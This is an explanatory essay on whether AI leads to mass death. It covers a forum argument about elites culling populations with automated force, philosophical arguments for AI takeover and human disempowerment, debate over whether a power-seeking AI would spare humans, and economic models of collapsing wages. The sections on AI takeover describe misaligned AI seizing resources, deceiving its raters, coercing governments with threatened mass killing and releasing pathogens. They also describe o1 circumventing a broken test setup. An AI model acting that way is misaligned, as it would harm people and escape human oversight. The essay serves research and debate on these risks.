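YonatanK, a software developer who posts under that name on the forum LessWrong, has developed the conditional argument in an essay called "Populectomy". The word is the author's coinage for a massive, violent reduction of the population. A LessWrong post, *A long-form iteration of my "AI will lead to massive violent population reduction" argument*, summarises it, and the reasoning has four steps:

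1. Killing very many people has required many willing helpers.
2. The helpers do not want to be killed themselves, so cooperating with other people works better than eliminating them.
3. Automated force removes the need for helpers.
4. The restraint on mass killing therefore ends, and so does a civilization of billions.

YonatanK presents deliberate culling as a rival to gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people because they need them, and YonatanK largely agrees. But if a small group kills everyone else, the few humans who remain are in charge, not disempowered.

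The four steps explain why killing would become easier, but not why anyone would want to kill. YonatanK gives a motive in other forum comments, arguing that a large population becomes a burden when machines can do human work. In this view, competition is winner-take-all, so a group that eliminated its rivals would no longer have to fear them. It could even stop developing AI, since further progress would be an unnecessary risk.

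One reader took the essay to mean that AI would have an incentive to keep human numbers low. YonatanK replied that the incentives in question are human ones, and that the machines could be perfectly obedient and far less capable than AGI. YonatanK compares this to the first atomic bomb. Before the test in July 1945, one fear was that the explosion might ignite the whole atmosphere, which corresponds to an AI that escapes control and kills everyone. A bomb that works as intended and kills the people in a city corresponds to an AI that obeys its owners.

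The essay is a warning. YonatanK thinks that people should resist AI development, and doubts that democratic politics will do it for them. They also believe that a better human future would have a very low population, which people might reach in a managed, non-violent way. Quoting only that belief could make YonatanK sound like part of the plot, as others did with Harari.

### Whether killers need helpers who fear being next

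The claim that mass killing requires many willing helpers fits many past atrocities. In Rwanda in 1994, large numbers of ordinary people took part in the killing, often with machetes. But nuclear weapons have already made the claim less true. Twelve men flew on the plane that bombed Hiroshima. Well over 100,000 people had worked on the bomb project, but most did not know what they were making, so they were hardly willing helpers. For decades, a few governments have been able to kill tens of millions of people with a small number of obedient crews, though none has done so to shrink the world's population.

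YonatanK could answer that nuclear war ruins land and invites retaliation, whereas newer weapons might be more selective. When someone suggested that only suicidal people would release a deadly pathogen, YonatanK asked why they couldn't get a vaccine from AI. This is a reasonable reply to one deterrent, but it still assumes that the killers want most people dead.

The fear of being next has been a poor restraint on genocide. The killers usually belong to a different group from the victims, so they have little reason to expect the same fate. Even justified fear does not always stop people. Genrikh Yagoda and Nikolai Yezhov each ran Stalin's secret police during the purges, and the regime then shot both of them.

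Killing a minority has never required robots, but a plan to kill nearly everyone would be different, because the soldiers, pilots and laboratory workers who carried it out would have parents, children and friends among the victims. Their refusal would be a serious obstacle that automation might remove. YonatanK's argument is therefore stronger for a cull of billions than for the killing of a minority.

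This also counts against the claim that elites are planning a cull now. They still rely on human helpers. Nearly all of those helpers would be targets or would love someone who was, and any one of them could expose the plan. A small group with a pathogen might need fewer people, which is one reason Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy of omnicide has a category for individuals.

Anyone who controlled automated weapons would still depend on other people at first, because drones need factories, spare parts, fuel and software updates. As long as people provide these, technicians could refuse to cooperate, as soldiers once could. This last restraint would disappear only when machines could also build and repair other machines. That change would matter as much for coups as for whether states need their citizens.

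### Whether anyone would want to

Fear of being unable to find helpers stops people from killing, but so do affection, conscience, religion, habit and the wish to live in a populated world. The last step of YonatanK's argument works only if these other restraints have little effect once helpers are unnecessary.

*$500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk* (YonatanK, June 2025) offered money to readers who would take the argument seriously. The most detailed reply came from Mitchell Porter, a regular commenter on AI. Porter thinks that leaders of great powers may be capable of terrible acts but "generally aren't omnicidal". If one country gained an overwhelming advantage, he expects it would disarm its rivals, perhaps by stripping them of advanced technology and reducing their people to a peasant's life. He says much the same of AI company leaders. Billionaires who buy bunkers in New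 Zealand are trying to survive a disaster, which doesn't mean they intend to cause one.

Porter does describe one motive for a cull, the belief that the alternative would be worse, using Vernor Vinge's novel *The Peace War*. In the novel, a group of scientists seizes power from the American and Russian governments. Plagues then kill most of humanity, and Vinge hints that the group may have released them. The rulers keep advanced technology for themselves because they believe humanity would otherwise destroy itself.

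YonatanK was wary of drawing lessons from fiction, which needs oppressed heroes for its rulers to fight. In YonatanK's view, a rational ruler would avoid creating the oppression and so would have no rebels to guard against. Applied to Porter's prediction, this argument suggests that a ruler who only disarmed people would never be finished, because their children may rebuild what their parents lost, while killing them would remove the risk of rebellion. But automation makes people easier to guard as well as easier to kill. A ruler with ten million drones could watch a disarmed population for generations, and would have less need to kill it.

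YonatanK's comments also suggest a more plausible route to violence than a dislike of people seen as useless. AI firms might capture governments while the rest of the population resisted, and the conflict could become extremely violent. The firms would then be killing people out of fear, which is much closer to how civil wars and massacres have started. However, a government that wins a civil war does not usually go on to kill everyone who lost.

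Other commenters thought the danger deserved some concern. Chris Leong suspects that some people have malicious aims that better information would not change. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, agrees that the risk is neglected. But he doubts that using obedient AI to kill most of humanity would be an existential catastrophe, because whoever did it would probably rebuild civilization afterwards. If 1% of humanity survived, about 80 million people, and the population grew by 1% a year, it would return to 8 billion in about 460 years. That might leave most of humanity's potential intact, so it might not count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions. YonatanK objects that most people care far more about whether they and their families are killed than about humanity's potential, and it would be strange to treat the death of 99% of humanity as minor because the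 survivors could have many descendants.

### How far rivals would deter one another

Porter also objects that no country has ever had the kind of lead the scenario requires. There is "always a rival hot on the leader's trail", or several powers are evenly matched. A government that set out to kill the people of other countries would expect those countries to strike back, with nuclear weapons if they had them. Rivals would also have reason to act early if they saw one state building an army of machines large enough to kill them all.

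Deterrence protects people from foreign governments much better than from their own. The Khmer Rouge killed or starved well over a million Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. No outside power deterred them, although a Vietnamese invasion eventually drove them out. Several automated states could deter each other from attacking while each did as it liked to its own population.

A very large lead in AI might also remove the balance. Porter concedes that the technology could give the leader an unprecedented advantage, but he thinks the leader would have little time to use it before more capable AI was in charge. If he is right, a human-led cull is less likely, but humans would still lose control to AI.

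### What it would cost to feed everyone

The claim that a large population would be a burden is partly a claim about money. Suppose that feeding one person costs 3 dollars a day. For 8 billion people, the yearly cost is

$$8 \times 10^{9} \times 3 \times 365 \approx 8.8 \times 10^{12} \text{ dollars},$$

or about 8.8 trillion dollars. World output is now more than 110 trillion dollars a year, so this would be roughly 8% of it. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger and food cost the same, the share would fall to about 0.08%.

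Thirty dollars a day would pay for a person's food, modest housing and medicine in much of the world. Providing that to everyone would cost about 88 trillion dollars a year, which is most of what the world produces today but only about 0.8% of the larger economy. Rulers who killed people to save that money would be taking an enormous risk for very little gain. By this arithmetic, Harari's guess in 2015 that food would not be a problem looks reasonable.

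But the low cost of supporting everyone doesn't give anyone a reason to do it. The LessWrong post *An appeal to AI superintelligence* makes this point about AI systems that might preserve humanity as an example of a species, arguing that conserving three-toed sloths takes a few thousand animals rather than a billion. A human elite that cared only about the survival of *Homo sapiens* would likewise need to keep only a small population alive. An elite that cared even slightly about the people themselves would have reason to support all of them, and that slight concern might be enough if doing so took only 0.08% of output.

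People already support many who produce nothing. Many people with profound disabilities will never work, vote or fight, yet many rich countries pay for their care throughout their lives, even when it costs far more than 3 dollars a day. Economic uselessness clearly does not have to lead to killing. Families and taxpayers also support children, retired people and those too ill to work, but these examples are weaker evidence because children will work later, pensioners can vote, and taxpayers expect to grow old themselves.

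### What past killers wanted

Genocides have not usually been motivated by a belief that the victims were useless, either. The Nazis regarded Jews as a racial enemy and a hidden power behind Germany's misfortunes, and they murdered skilled Jewish workers during a labour shortage. The organisers of the Rwandan genocide portrayed Tutsi civilians as accomplices of a rebel army. In both cases, the killers claimed to be defending themselves. In his talk about cabals, Harari said that Nazism began as a conspiracy theory.

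The Nazi regime is an important exception. From 1939, it killed disabled people in hospitals and institutions, and its propaganda emphasized the cost of feeding and housing them. Beliefs about heredity also drove the programme, but the regime did treat people's inability to work as a reason to kill them. The care that disabled people receive today therefore depends on values and institutions that a government can destroy.

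People have also killed others to take their land. In California in the mid-19th century, settlers and militias killed thousands of Native Americans while taking their land. The settlers sometimes used Native labour, so uselessness does not explain the killing.

These cases suggest that if an automated elite ever turned to mass killing, it would probably do so because it believed the rest of humanity was dangerous or wanted something other people were using. YonatanK's argument is more convincing when it includes those motives than when it relies only on people being useless. Nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of such killing, because no group has ever had the automated power the argument describes.

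### How neglect could kill without a decision

People could also die because nobody decided to keep them alive. The figure of 0.08% assumes that feeding a person still costs 3 dollars a day when the economy is a hundred times larger. Technology might lower that cost, but AI-run firms might also outbid farmers for land and energy. If this raised the cost of food a hundredfold, to 300 dollars a day, feeding everyone would again take about 8% of world output. A person without a job or property could not afford food at either price.

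Something similar has happened without any machines. During the Irish famine of the late 1840s, blight destroyed the potatoes the poor lived on, and about a million people died while merchants kept exporting other food. Most historians do not think the British government planned to exterminate the Irish. It did too little to relieve the famine, partly because many officials believed they should leave the market alone.

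Healthranger's post starts from a version of this worry, that machines and people will compete for land, water and energy. It then claims that the people building AI are already planning to eliminate the competition, which goes beyond the evidence. Firms that outbid people for farmland need not want to harm them, any more than the grain merchants did.

As in Critch and Tsimerman's story about solar panels, people would starve only if governments also failed them, since the machine economy could afford to feed everyone even if food cost 300 dollars a day. A secure income or a legal right to land might prevent such a famine, but exposing a secret plot would not.

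Neglect can also turn into deliberate killing without anyone planning to reduce the population. If officials who had tolerated a famine then sent drones to keep starving people away from the remaining farms, they would be killing those people on purpose.

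## Whether AI systems that took power would kill people

The best-known warning about AI is that it will kill everyone, even though hardly anyone wants it to. The warning rests on three claims: that AI systems will gain enormous power, that humans will lose theirs as a result, and that the humans will then die. Most of the debate has been about the first claim. Someone could accept it and still reject the other two, since one party can gain power without another losing it, and people without power may go on living.

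### From AI power to human disempowerment

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) argues in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* that writers have neglected the step from AI gaining power to humans losing it. This step looks easier than it is because "power" has two meanings. One is power over people, the ability to make them do things they would not otherwise do, and anyone who holds it illegitimately disempowers them by definition. The other is the power to do things, which one person can gain without others losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich and can do more than before, and the patients can do more too.

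The standard reason to expect AI systems to seek power is that money, computers and energy help with almost any goal. This suggests that they would seek the ability to do things, which does not directly imply that people would lose anything.

Bales therefore looks for particular ways AI's gains could become people's losses. AI systems might dominate people by using illegitimate power over them. They might leave people unable to find food and shelter or build a worthwhile life. He calls this incapacitation, and it is close to absolute disempowerment. Or they might take over the decisions that shape civilization, which he calls disenfranchisement.

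An AI system could want to control people for their labour, or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. A weak system could not control people, while a very strong one would gain little from their work and have little to fear from them. To dominate people for these reasons, a system would have to fall in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, and Bales leaves open whether such a zone exists. Force would also have to work better than trade. A system that attacked people would risk retaliation, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, so it might do better to pay people.

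An AI system that seizes the land and energy people depend on can ruin them without controlling anyone. Greater capability only makes this easier, so the danger is not confined to a narrow range of capability. It depends on how many resources the system's goal calls for. A stock-trading system that only has to advise on one trade within the next minute needs very little, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could always use more.

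Bales imagines that even very ambitious AI systems might leave humanity most of Earth's resources while controlling the rest of the Milky Way, either because they care slightly about people or because humans have weapons that make an attack too risky. Humanity would have no say in the galaxy's future but could still run a flourishing society on Earth. Bales considers the case for radical disempowerment relatively strong if AI systems are far more capable than people and have unlimited goals, but he finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative.

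### Dung's argument for disempowerment by 2100

The philosopher Leonard Dung reaches a much bolder conclusion, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His argument has five premises:

1. By 2100, humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity is able to build such AI, someone will.
3. If someone does, at least some of this AI will be misaligned with its designers' wishes.
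4. If so, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, it will succeed by 2100.

The conclusion follows logically, so anyone who rejects it must doubt at least one premise. Dung also invites readers to assign probabilities to the premises. If someone gave each of the first four an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, and treated the fifth as certain, the conclusion would have a probability of $0.8^4$, or about 41%. At 50% each, it would be about 6%. Dung considers the product a lower bound, because people might also deliberately build an AI to seize power.

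The fifth premise is almost true by definition, since Dung calls an AI capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried. The argument therefore depends heavily on the first premise, which he supports mainly with the progress language models have made as developers used more data and computing power. He bases the second premise on commercial and military competition. Many companies and governments want powerful AI, whereas nuclear weapons require large state projects and do little for economic growth.

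Dung expects misalignment because designers cannot list everything people care about, and because a system that behaves well in training may behave differently elsewhere. People would not get a second attempt after a successful takeover. One critic replies that language models usually do what their users mean, and that each generation of aligned AI could help align the next. Dung answers that a more powerful system might learn to deceive the people who rate its behaviour.

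The fourth premise is easier to dispute. Dung argues that seizing control would help with almost any goal, because it brings resources and stops people from interfering. One objection is that countries also have conflicting goals, but they usually bargain or trade because war is destructive and they might lose. Dung replies that a unified AI that was indifferent to people and strong enough to win would probably try to take control.

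That is a fair reply for a single system that faces only humans, but it works less well in a world with many AI systems. A system that could overpower the world of 2026 might be unable to overpower one that already contained thousands of equally clever systems. Dung's third premise is more plausible if there are many developers, since one careless developer is enough, but having many developers also makes it harder for any one system to be "capable" in his strong sense.

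The critic also objects that Dung does not separate relative from absolute disempowerment. Dung says he mainly meant permanent oppression or extinction, but that meaning makes the fourth premise harder to support. Bales points out that an AI might only have to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do.

Dung considers extinction the most likely form of disempowerment. He finds it hard to see why an advanced AI that did not need human labour would keep disempowered people alive.

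### Why an indifferent AI might kill

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put a similar conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They do not think AI would have to hate people to kill them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that people are made out of atoms that an AI "can use for something else".

In an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares explained the reasoning for an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI would seek energy, and living things contain some. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the living world yields roughly ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. The AI could take both this energy and the Sun's far larger supply, and surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would leave Earth to freeze.

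By that figure, though, the living world hardly matters as fuel. Burning all of it would yield less energy than the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second. Christiano, replying to Soares, thought that rapid industrial growth was more likely to kill people by wrecking the climate, and that this mattered more than collectors around the Sun.

An indifferent AI might also kill people because they were a threat. People who had built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another that might be a serious rival to the first. Soares thinks that killing people would be much easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent this. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, disagrees. He thinks an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, because the guards would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive.

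An AI could also kill people intentionally during the takeover, for example in a war or by releasing a pathogen to weaken resistance.

Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car was invented. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around. He agrees that an AI that felt this way about people would not kill them, but says nobody yet knows how to build one.

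### What it would cost to leave Earth its sunlight

Enthusiasts for rapid AI development sometimes argue that the solar system is so large that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky answers them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Sunlight spreads out in all directions, and Earth catches only what falls on a disc of its own radius, about 6,370 km, at a distance of about 149.6 million km. Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

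$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{6{,}370}{2 \times 149{,}600{,}000}\right)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

An AI that enclosed the Sun but left a gap for Earth would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 from his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but that is no reason to expect that he would want to.

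Yudkowsky doubts that people could buy the sunlight either. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example of two countries that make hot dogs and buns, trade saves the more productive country one hour of labour out of 26 and the other five hours out of 50. But the calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. An AI might get more from the land and sunlight that keep workers alive than from their work, and then it would gain by taking the land.

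The argument also assumes that at least one AI would want all the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky expects this because companies profit from systems that keep trying when a problem is hard. He points to o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In one hacking test, the program o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, so o1 found another way to start it and made it output the answer. In his view, an AI content with one solar panel in the woods would be a commercial failure, and its makers would build a more ambitious one.

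This explains why companies might train persistent systems, but a system can persist at a task without having a goal that requires a star's energy. Yudkowsky also argues that a system with many uncontrolled goals would probably have at least one that it could always use more energy to pursue. As Bales says, it is an open empirical question whether AI systems will have such goals.

### Where Yudkowsky and his critics part

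Several readers objected that Arnault is a poor example of someone who won't give away a small part of his wealth. He has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times the sum in Yudkowsky's example. Yudkowsky's narrower point was that whether Arnault will pay for something depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and hardly at all on how rich he is.

Keeping people alive would also take very little of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is roughly two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output, although growing their food would take much more. An AI that cared about people could therefore keep them alive even if the Sun produced far less energy.

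His critics accept that keeping people alive would take very few resources, and both sides expect that an indifferent AI would not spare them. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, says that an all-powerful AI with no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. The two sides disagree about whether AI systems that had seized power would have such a reason. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment. Christiano and Greenblatt think that an AI could easily end up caring slightly even if its developers had failed to align it.

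Christiano guesses that killing people would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that to protect the environment or avoid killing strangers they mostly don't care about. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy, and sees many ways it might come to care slightly about the civilization that created it. He could believe the probability that it would care is as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

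Soares replies that humans don't care about weaker creatures in quite the way Christiano's argument requires. In the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but he would rather spend it satisfying them in a way that eventually led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship. An AI might likewise spend the few resources it set aside for humanity on something it liked better than the humans who already exist.

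The fish example is a stronger objection to Christiano's view than the Arnault example, because an AI could care about people and still replace them. But it shows only that slight care can go wrong. People who protect an old forest often want that particular forest and would not accept a better one in exchange.

An AI might also spare people because someone else valued them. It might expect to meet aliens who would trade for living humans, or suspect that it was in a simulation run by someone who rewarded kindness. Greenblatt and Christiano also consider an argument for cooperating with distant beings an AI could never meet. The AI's choice would be evidence of what similar minds elsewhere choose, so it might do well to act as it hopes they will.

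Whenever Soares has looked closely at that argument, he has found it confused. He thinks it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he would count most such futures as death. Greenblatt does not count copying people into computers as death if they consent or would be fine with it on reflection. They therefore disagree partly about what counts as survival.

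### How a struggle for power could kill

If AI systems cared only slightly about people, that concern would do little to protect people during a war between AIs. Christiano thinks that competition between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI without rivals loses almost nothing by delaying its expansion for a few days to keep Earth habitable, but an AI at war with another could lose everything by waiting that long. Soares expects a single system to gain a decisive lead fairly quickly, so he gives less weight to long fights over resources.

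Weaker AI systems might kill more people in a takeover than stronger ones. A system with overwhelming power could disarm people without killing them. One that could barely win might threaten mass killing to make governments back down, and carry out the threat if they refused. It might also kill most people afterwards because it could not otherwise be sure of keeping power.

Greenblatt adds that failed takeovers could be deadly too, for instance if one of many rogue systems started a pandemic. But an AI that needed human allies for a time would have a reason to spare people. It is hard to say whether a more capable AI would be safer, because it would have less need to fight people but could also transform the planet faster.

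### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, but he shows how his estimates relate to each other. In all of them, he assumes that misaligned AI has seized effectively all power, so they exclude deaths that might follow if people lost influence without a takeover.

He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive. He puts the chance that a slight reason would not be enough at 20%, for example because the AI was impatient or racing against rivals. This gives 85% × 80%, or about a 70% chance that slight concern would protect most people from industrial growth. He raises this to about 75% because some AI systems might care much more, or might not want to expand quickly.

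| Cause of death | How many people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a large share die | 15% |
| A wish to kill people or change them drastically | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover, including efforts to keep power | About 25% of people on average, if industry has not caused extinction | 5% |

The extinction figures add up to about 25%. If humanity survives, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of deaths is

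$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

or about half of everyone alive. This is an average over very different outcomes, some with hardly any deaths and some with no survivors. It also isn't a forecast that AI will cause extinction with 25% probability. If the chance of a takeover were 10%, his figures would imply a 2.5% chance of extinction by this route.

Estimates of how likely an AI takeover is to kill people vary, and some have been revised. In the discussion of Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered it to perhaps 20%. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. One reader of Greenblatt's notes shared many of his intuitions but put the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10–15%. Using 15% instead of 85% in Greenblatt's first calculation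 lowers the chance that slight concern protects people from about 70% to 12%. Nobody has a way to measure how likely AI systems that do not yet exist are to have this concern.

Survivors might also live in grim conditions. An AI with very little concern for people could keep them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans, since preserving Earth would take more resources than preserving its inhabitants. Survivors would still be disempowered, so Greenblatt thinks most people should act much the same whether a takeover would kill 25% of humanity or 90%.

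Shulman thinks the difference matters because, as YonatanK also argued, most people care above all about whether they and their families will be killed. If campaigners call death almost certain when the evidence does not support it, they could frighten people into backing a cause, the fate of distant galaxies, that matters more to the campaigners.

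## Whether humans would lose influence over the economy

People could also lose power to AI systems that never try to seize it. Kulveit and colleagues argue in six claims that ordinary competition could lead there:

1. People take part in large systems such as economies, cultures and states. These systems broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People steer the systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also steer them without meaning to, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
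3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Failures spread from one system to another. A company that grows rich can buy influence over the law, then use the law to grow richer.
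6. If several systems drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually they may be unable to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the economic version with a cup of coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all help provide it, mostly for their own gain. The customer can pay for it because she is paid for her own work, so she gets her coffee even if nobody cares about her. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to people for their work, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

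If AI did the work, households would no longer earn wages for it. They would buy less, and firms would start producing for whoever had the money instead. People would lose influence in this way only if AI replaced most human work, the income moved away from people, and production followed the income.

Kulveit and colleagues describe the labour share, the part of national income paid for human work, as remarkably stable for over a century. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) uses a different official series, in which the share has fallen by about 19% since its peak in 1960 (for example, from 65% to about 53%). The paper attributes this fall, which began long before modern AI, to globalization, earlier automation and the rise of very large firms. Consumer spending nevertheless stayed at around 70% of the economy. Households evidently drew on other sources of money, such as pensions,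 dividends, benefits and borrowing, so a moderate fall in the labour share does not have to weaken people's influence as customers. Keeping up that spending would be much harder if the labour share fell to almost nothing.

### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Unlike earlier machines, AI could do the work of a person, yet firms could still buy and accumulate it like factories or trucks. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) calls it "artificial labour" for this reason. Training another surgeon takes years, but if an AI system could do the job, a hospital would only have to pay for more computing power and equipment.

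Kulveit and colleagues add that employers must follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social insurance when they hire people, but have few equivalent costs when they use AI. They also expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace. For example, a law firm that expects AI to do its junior work might stop hiring trainees. Ten years later it would have few experienced lawyers to promote and would need AI for the senior work too, even if AI had done the junior work less well than the firm expected.

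Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how automation could affect wages. They divide all human work into small tasks and rank the tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, from very little for adding up a column of numbers to a great deal for walking over rough ground. As computers improve, machines can do more of these tasks, leaving fewer that only people can do.

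The economy needs every kind of task, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. At first, automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, because machines supply plenty of everything else. But it also crowds people into fewer and fewer tasks. Eventually there are more people than those tasks can usefully employ, and some go back to work that machines can also do, for what a machine would earn. Workers stay scarce only while

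$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

where $K$ is the amount of capital, $L$ is the amount of labour and $\Phi$ is the share of tasks that machines can do.

The simulation starts with 4.6 units of capital, one unit of labour and machines that can do 60.8% of tasks. The ratio of capital to labour is then 4.6, while the ratio of tasks machines can do to tasks they can't is about 1.55, so workers are scarce and well paid. If capital never grew, workers would stop being scarce once machines could do about 82% of tasks, even though the other 18% still required people. By then, according to the model's equations, the wage would have fallen from about 1.4 units to 0.5.

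In practice firms would also build more machines, which would make workers scarcer again. Wages therefore depend on whether automation or investment moves faster, and Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | How much work machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and never all of them | They rise almost as fast as output, which grows by about 2% a year |
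| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then the rest slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

After the collapse in the 20-year scenario, the economy grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. Kulveit and colleagues use a curve inspired by these simulations to show why wages might rise without any sign of the collapse that follows.

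Korinek and Suh took the 5 and 20 years from a guess Hinton made in May 2023, so the simulations don't predict when any of this will happen. The collapse in both AGI scenarios follows from assuming that human tasks have a maximum difficulty, which machines eventually reach. If there were always enough harder tasks left for people, wages could rise forever. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) emphasizes that wages may also fall if automation is too fast, even if it is never complete.

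If AI also speeds up research in the model, the extra productivity raises wages along with other incomes. But workers do worse if production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh give such a resource 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and workers stop being scarce after about 25.

### Whether people would still have work worth paying for

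By the law of comparative advantage, people might keep a valuable role beside AI by doing the work where AI's advantage over them is smallest. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, argues that this would not preserve people's share of income. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it does not. Producing energy and delivering goods are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary.

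If people made all deliveries and AI did everything else, firms could produce more and more goods by building more computers, but the number of couriers would stay much the same. Deliveries would hold back the whole economy until firms used AI for those as well. The theory of comparative advantage does not rule this out. In the standard example with two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialise, and a large enough partner makes both goods and sets their prices.

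The couriers could still find work, but nobody would pay them more than it cost to have AI make the same deliveries. If that cost £40 a day, £40 would be the most a courier could earn. If computing power were in great demand elsewhere, the limit might be £400, which would be excellent pay. But the limit would not keep rising as the economy grew.

Restrepo also puts an upper limit on labour's share of income:

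$$\text{labour share} \leq \frac{\text{computing needed to replace people}}{\text{computing needed to replace people} + \text{all machine computing}}$$

He cites estimates that a human brain performs between $10^{16}$ and $10^{18}$ operations a second and that all the world's computers could perform about $10^{21}$. Eight billion brains would perform between 80,000 and 8 million times as many operations as all the computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, computers would match the brains in about 16 to 23 years, and labour's share could then be at most half. About seven more doublings would lower that limit to 1%. This assumes that a machine needs as much computing as a brain to do the same work, and it might need far more or far less.

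Restrepo is more optimistic about wages than about labour's share of income. He argues that workers as a group could not end up earning less than they did before AGI. If they did, some of them could move to a zone without AI, produce what people produced before AGI, and be better off.

Restrepo's guarantee is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because his starting point is an economy with no computing power, in which people do everything. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers without any machines would earn 0.5 units, the same as they earn after the collapse. They lose the extra pay that came from being scarce in an economy full of machines. The guarantee therefore allows a large pay cut from today's level. Restrepo also notes that it can fail if production needs land or other scarce resources, because people in the AI-free zone would have to outbid AI-run firms for them.

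Customers might also insist on dealing with people. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for humans, such as priest and judge. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Restrepo doubts that a preference for humans would protect much essential work. Few parents would refuse a far better doctor for their sick child just because it was an AI. But Restrepo thinks people might keep working in live performance and hospitality, partly because firms would have more valuable uses for their computers.

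A preference for human service can keep people employed, but it cannot by itself keep firms working mainly for people. Suppose people always spent 30% of their money on services from other people. Workers would then receive at least 30% of consumer spending, however cheap machine-made goods became. But if people accounted for only a tenth of all spending, and AI-run firms did the rest by buying chips and electricity from each other, those services would be only 3% of the total.

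Workers could also lose influence while their pay rises. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises wages but lowers labour's share of output, provided that firms can substitute it for workers fairly easily but not too easily. In an invented example where output doubles from 100 to 200 and total wages rise from 60 to 80, the average worker earns a third more, but labour's share falls from 60% to 40%, leaving workers with relatively less influence.

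### What the data on jobs and delegation show so far

Evidence from 2026 shows that AI use is spreading, but not that people have lost their place in the economy. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). Because the survey counts firms rather than the amount of work AI does, a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its newsletter counts as much as a bank that has automated its call centre. The answers also don't show whether anyone lost a job.

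At Stanford, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compare workers of different ages in occupations more or less exposed to AI. Their original 2025 study used records from ADP, a large payroll company. Their August 2026 update found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, though its title begins "No Widespread Displacement". The comparison is not an experiment, and employers may have cut junior hiring for other reasons, such as higher interest rates or overhiring after the pandemic. Some young workers may also have found jobs in other occupations.

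Anthropic published a more direct measure of delegation in September 2026, reporting that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The share rose sharply in six months, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work. The figure also covers only one AI company. Managers who delegate a project to Claude haven't lost control of it if they can still take it back.

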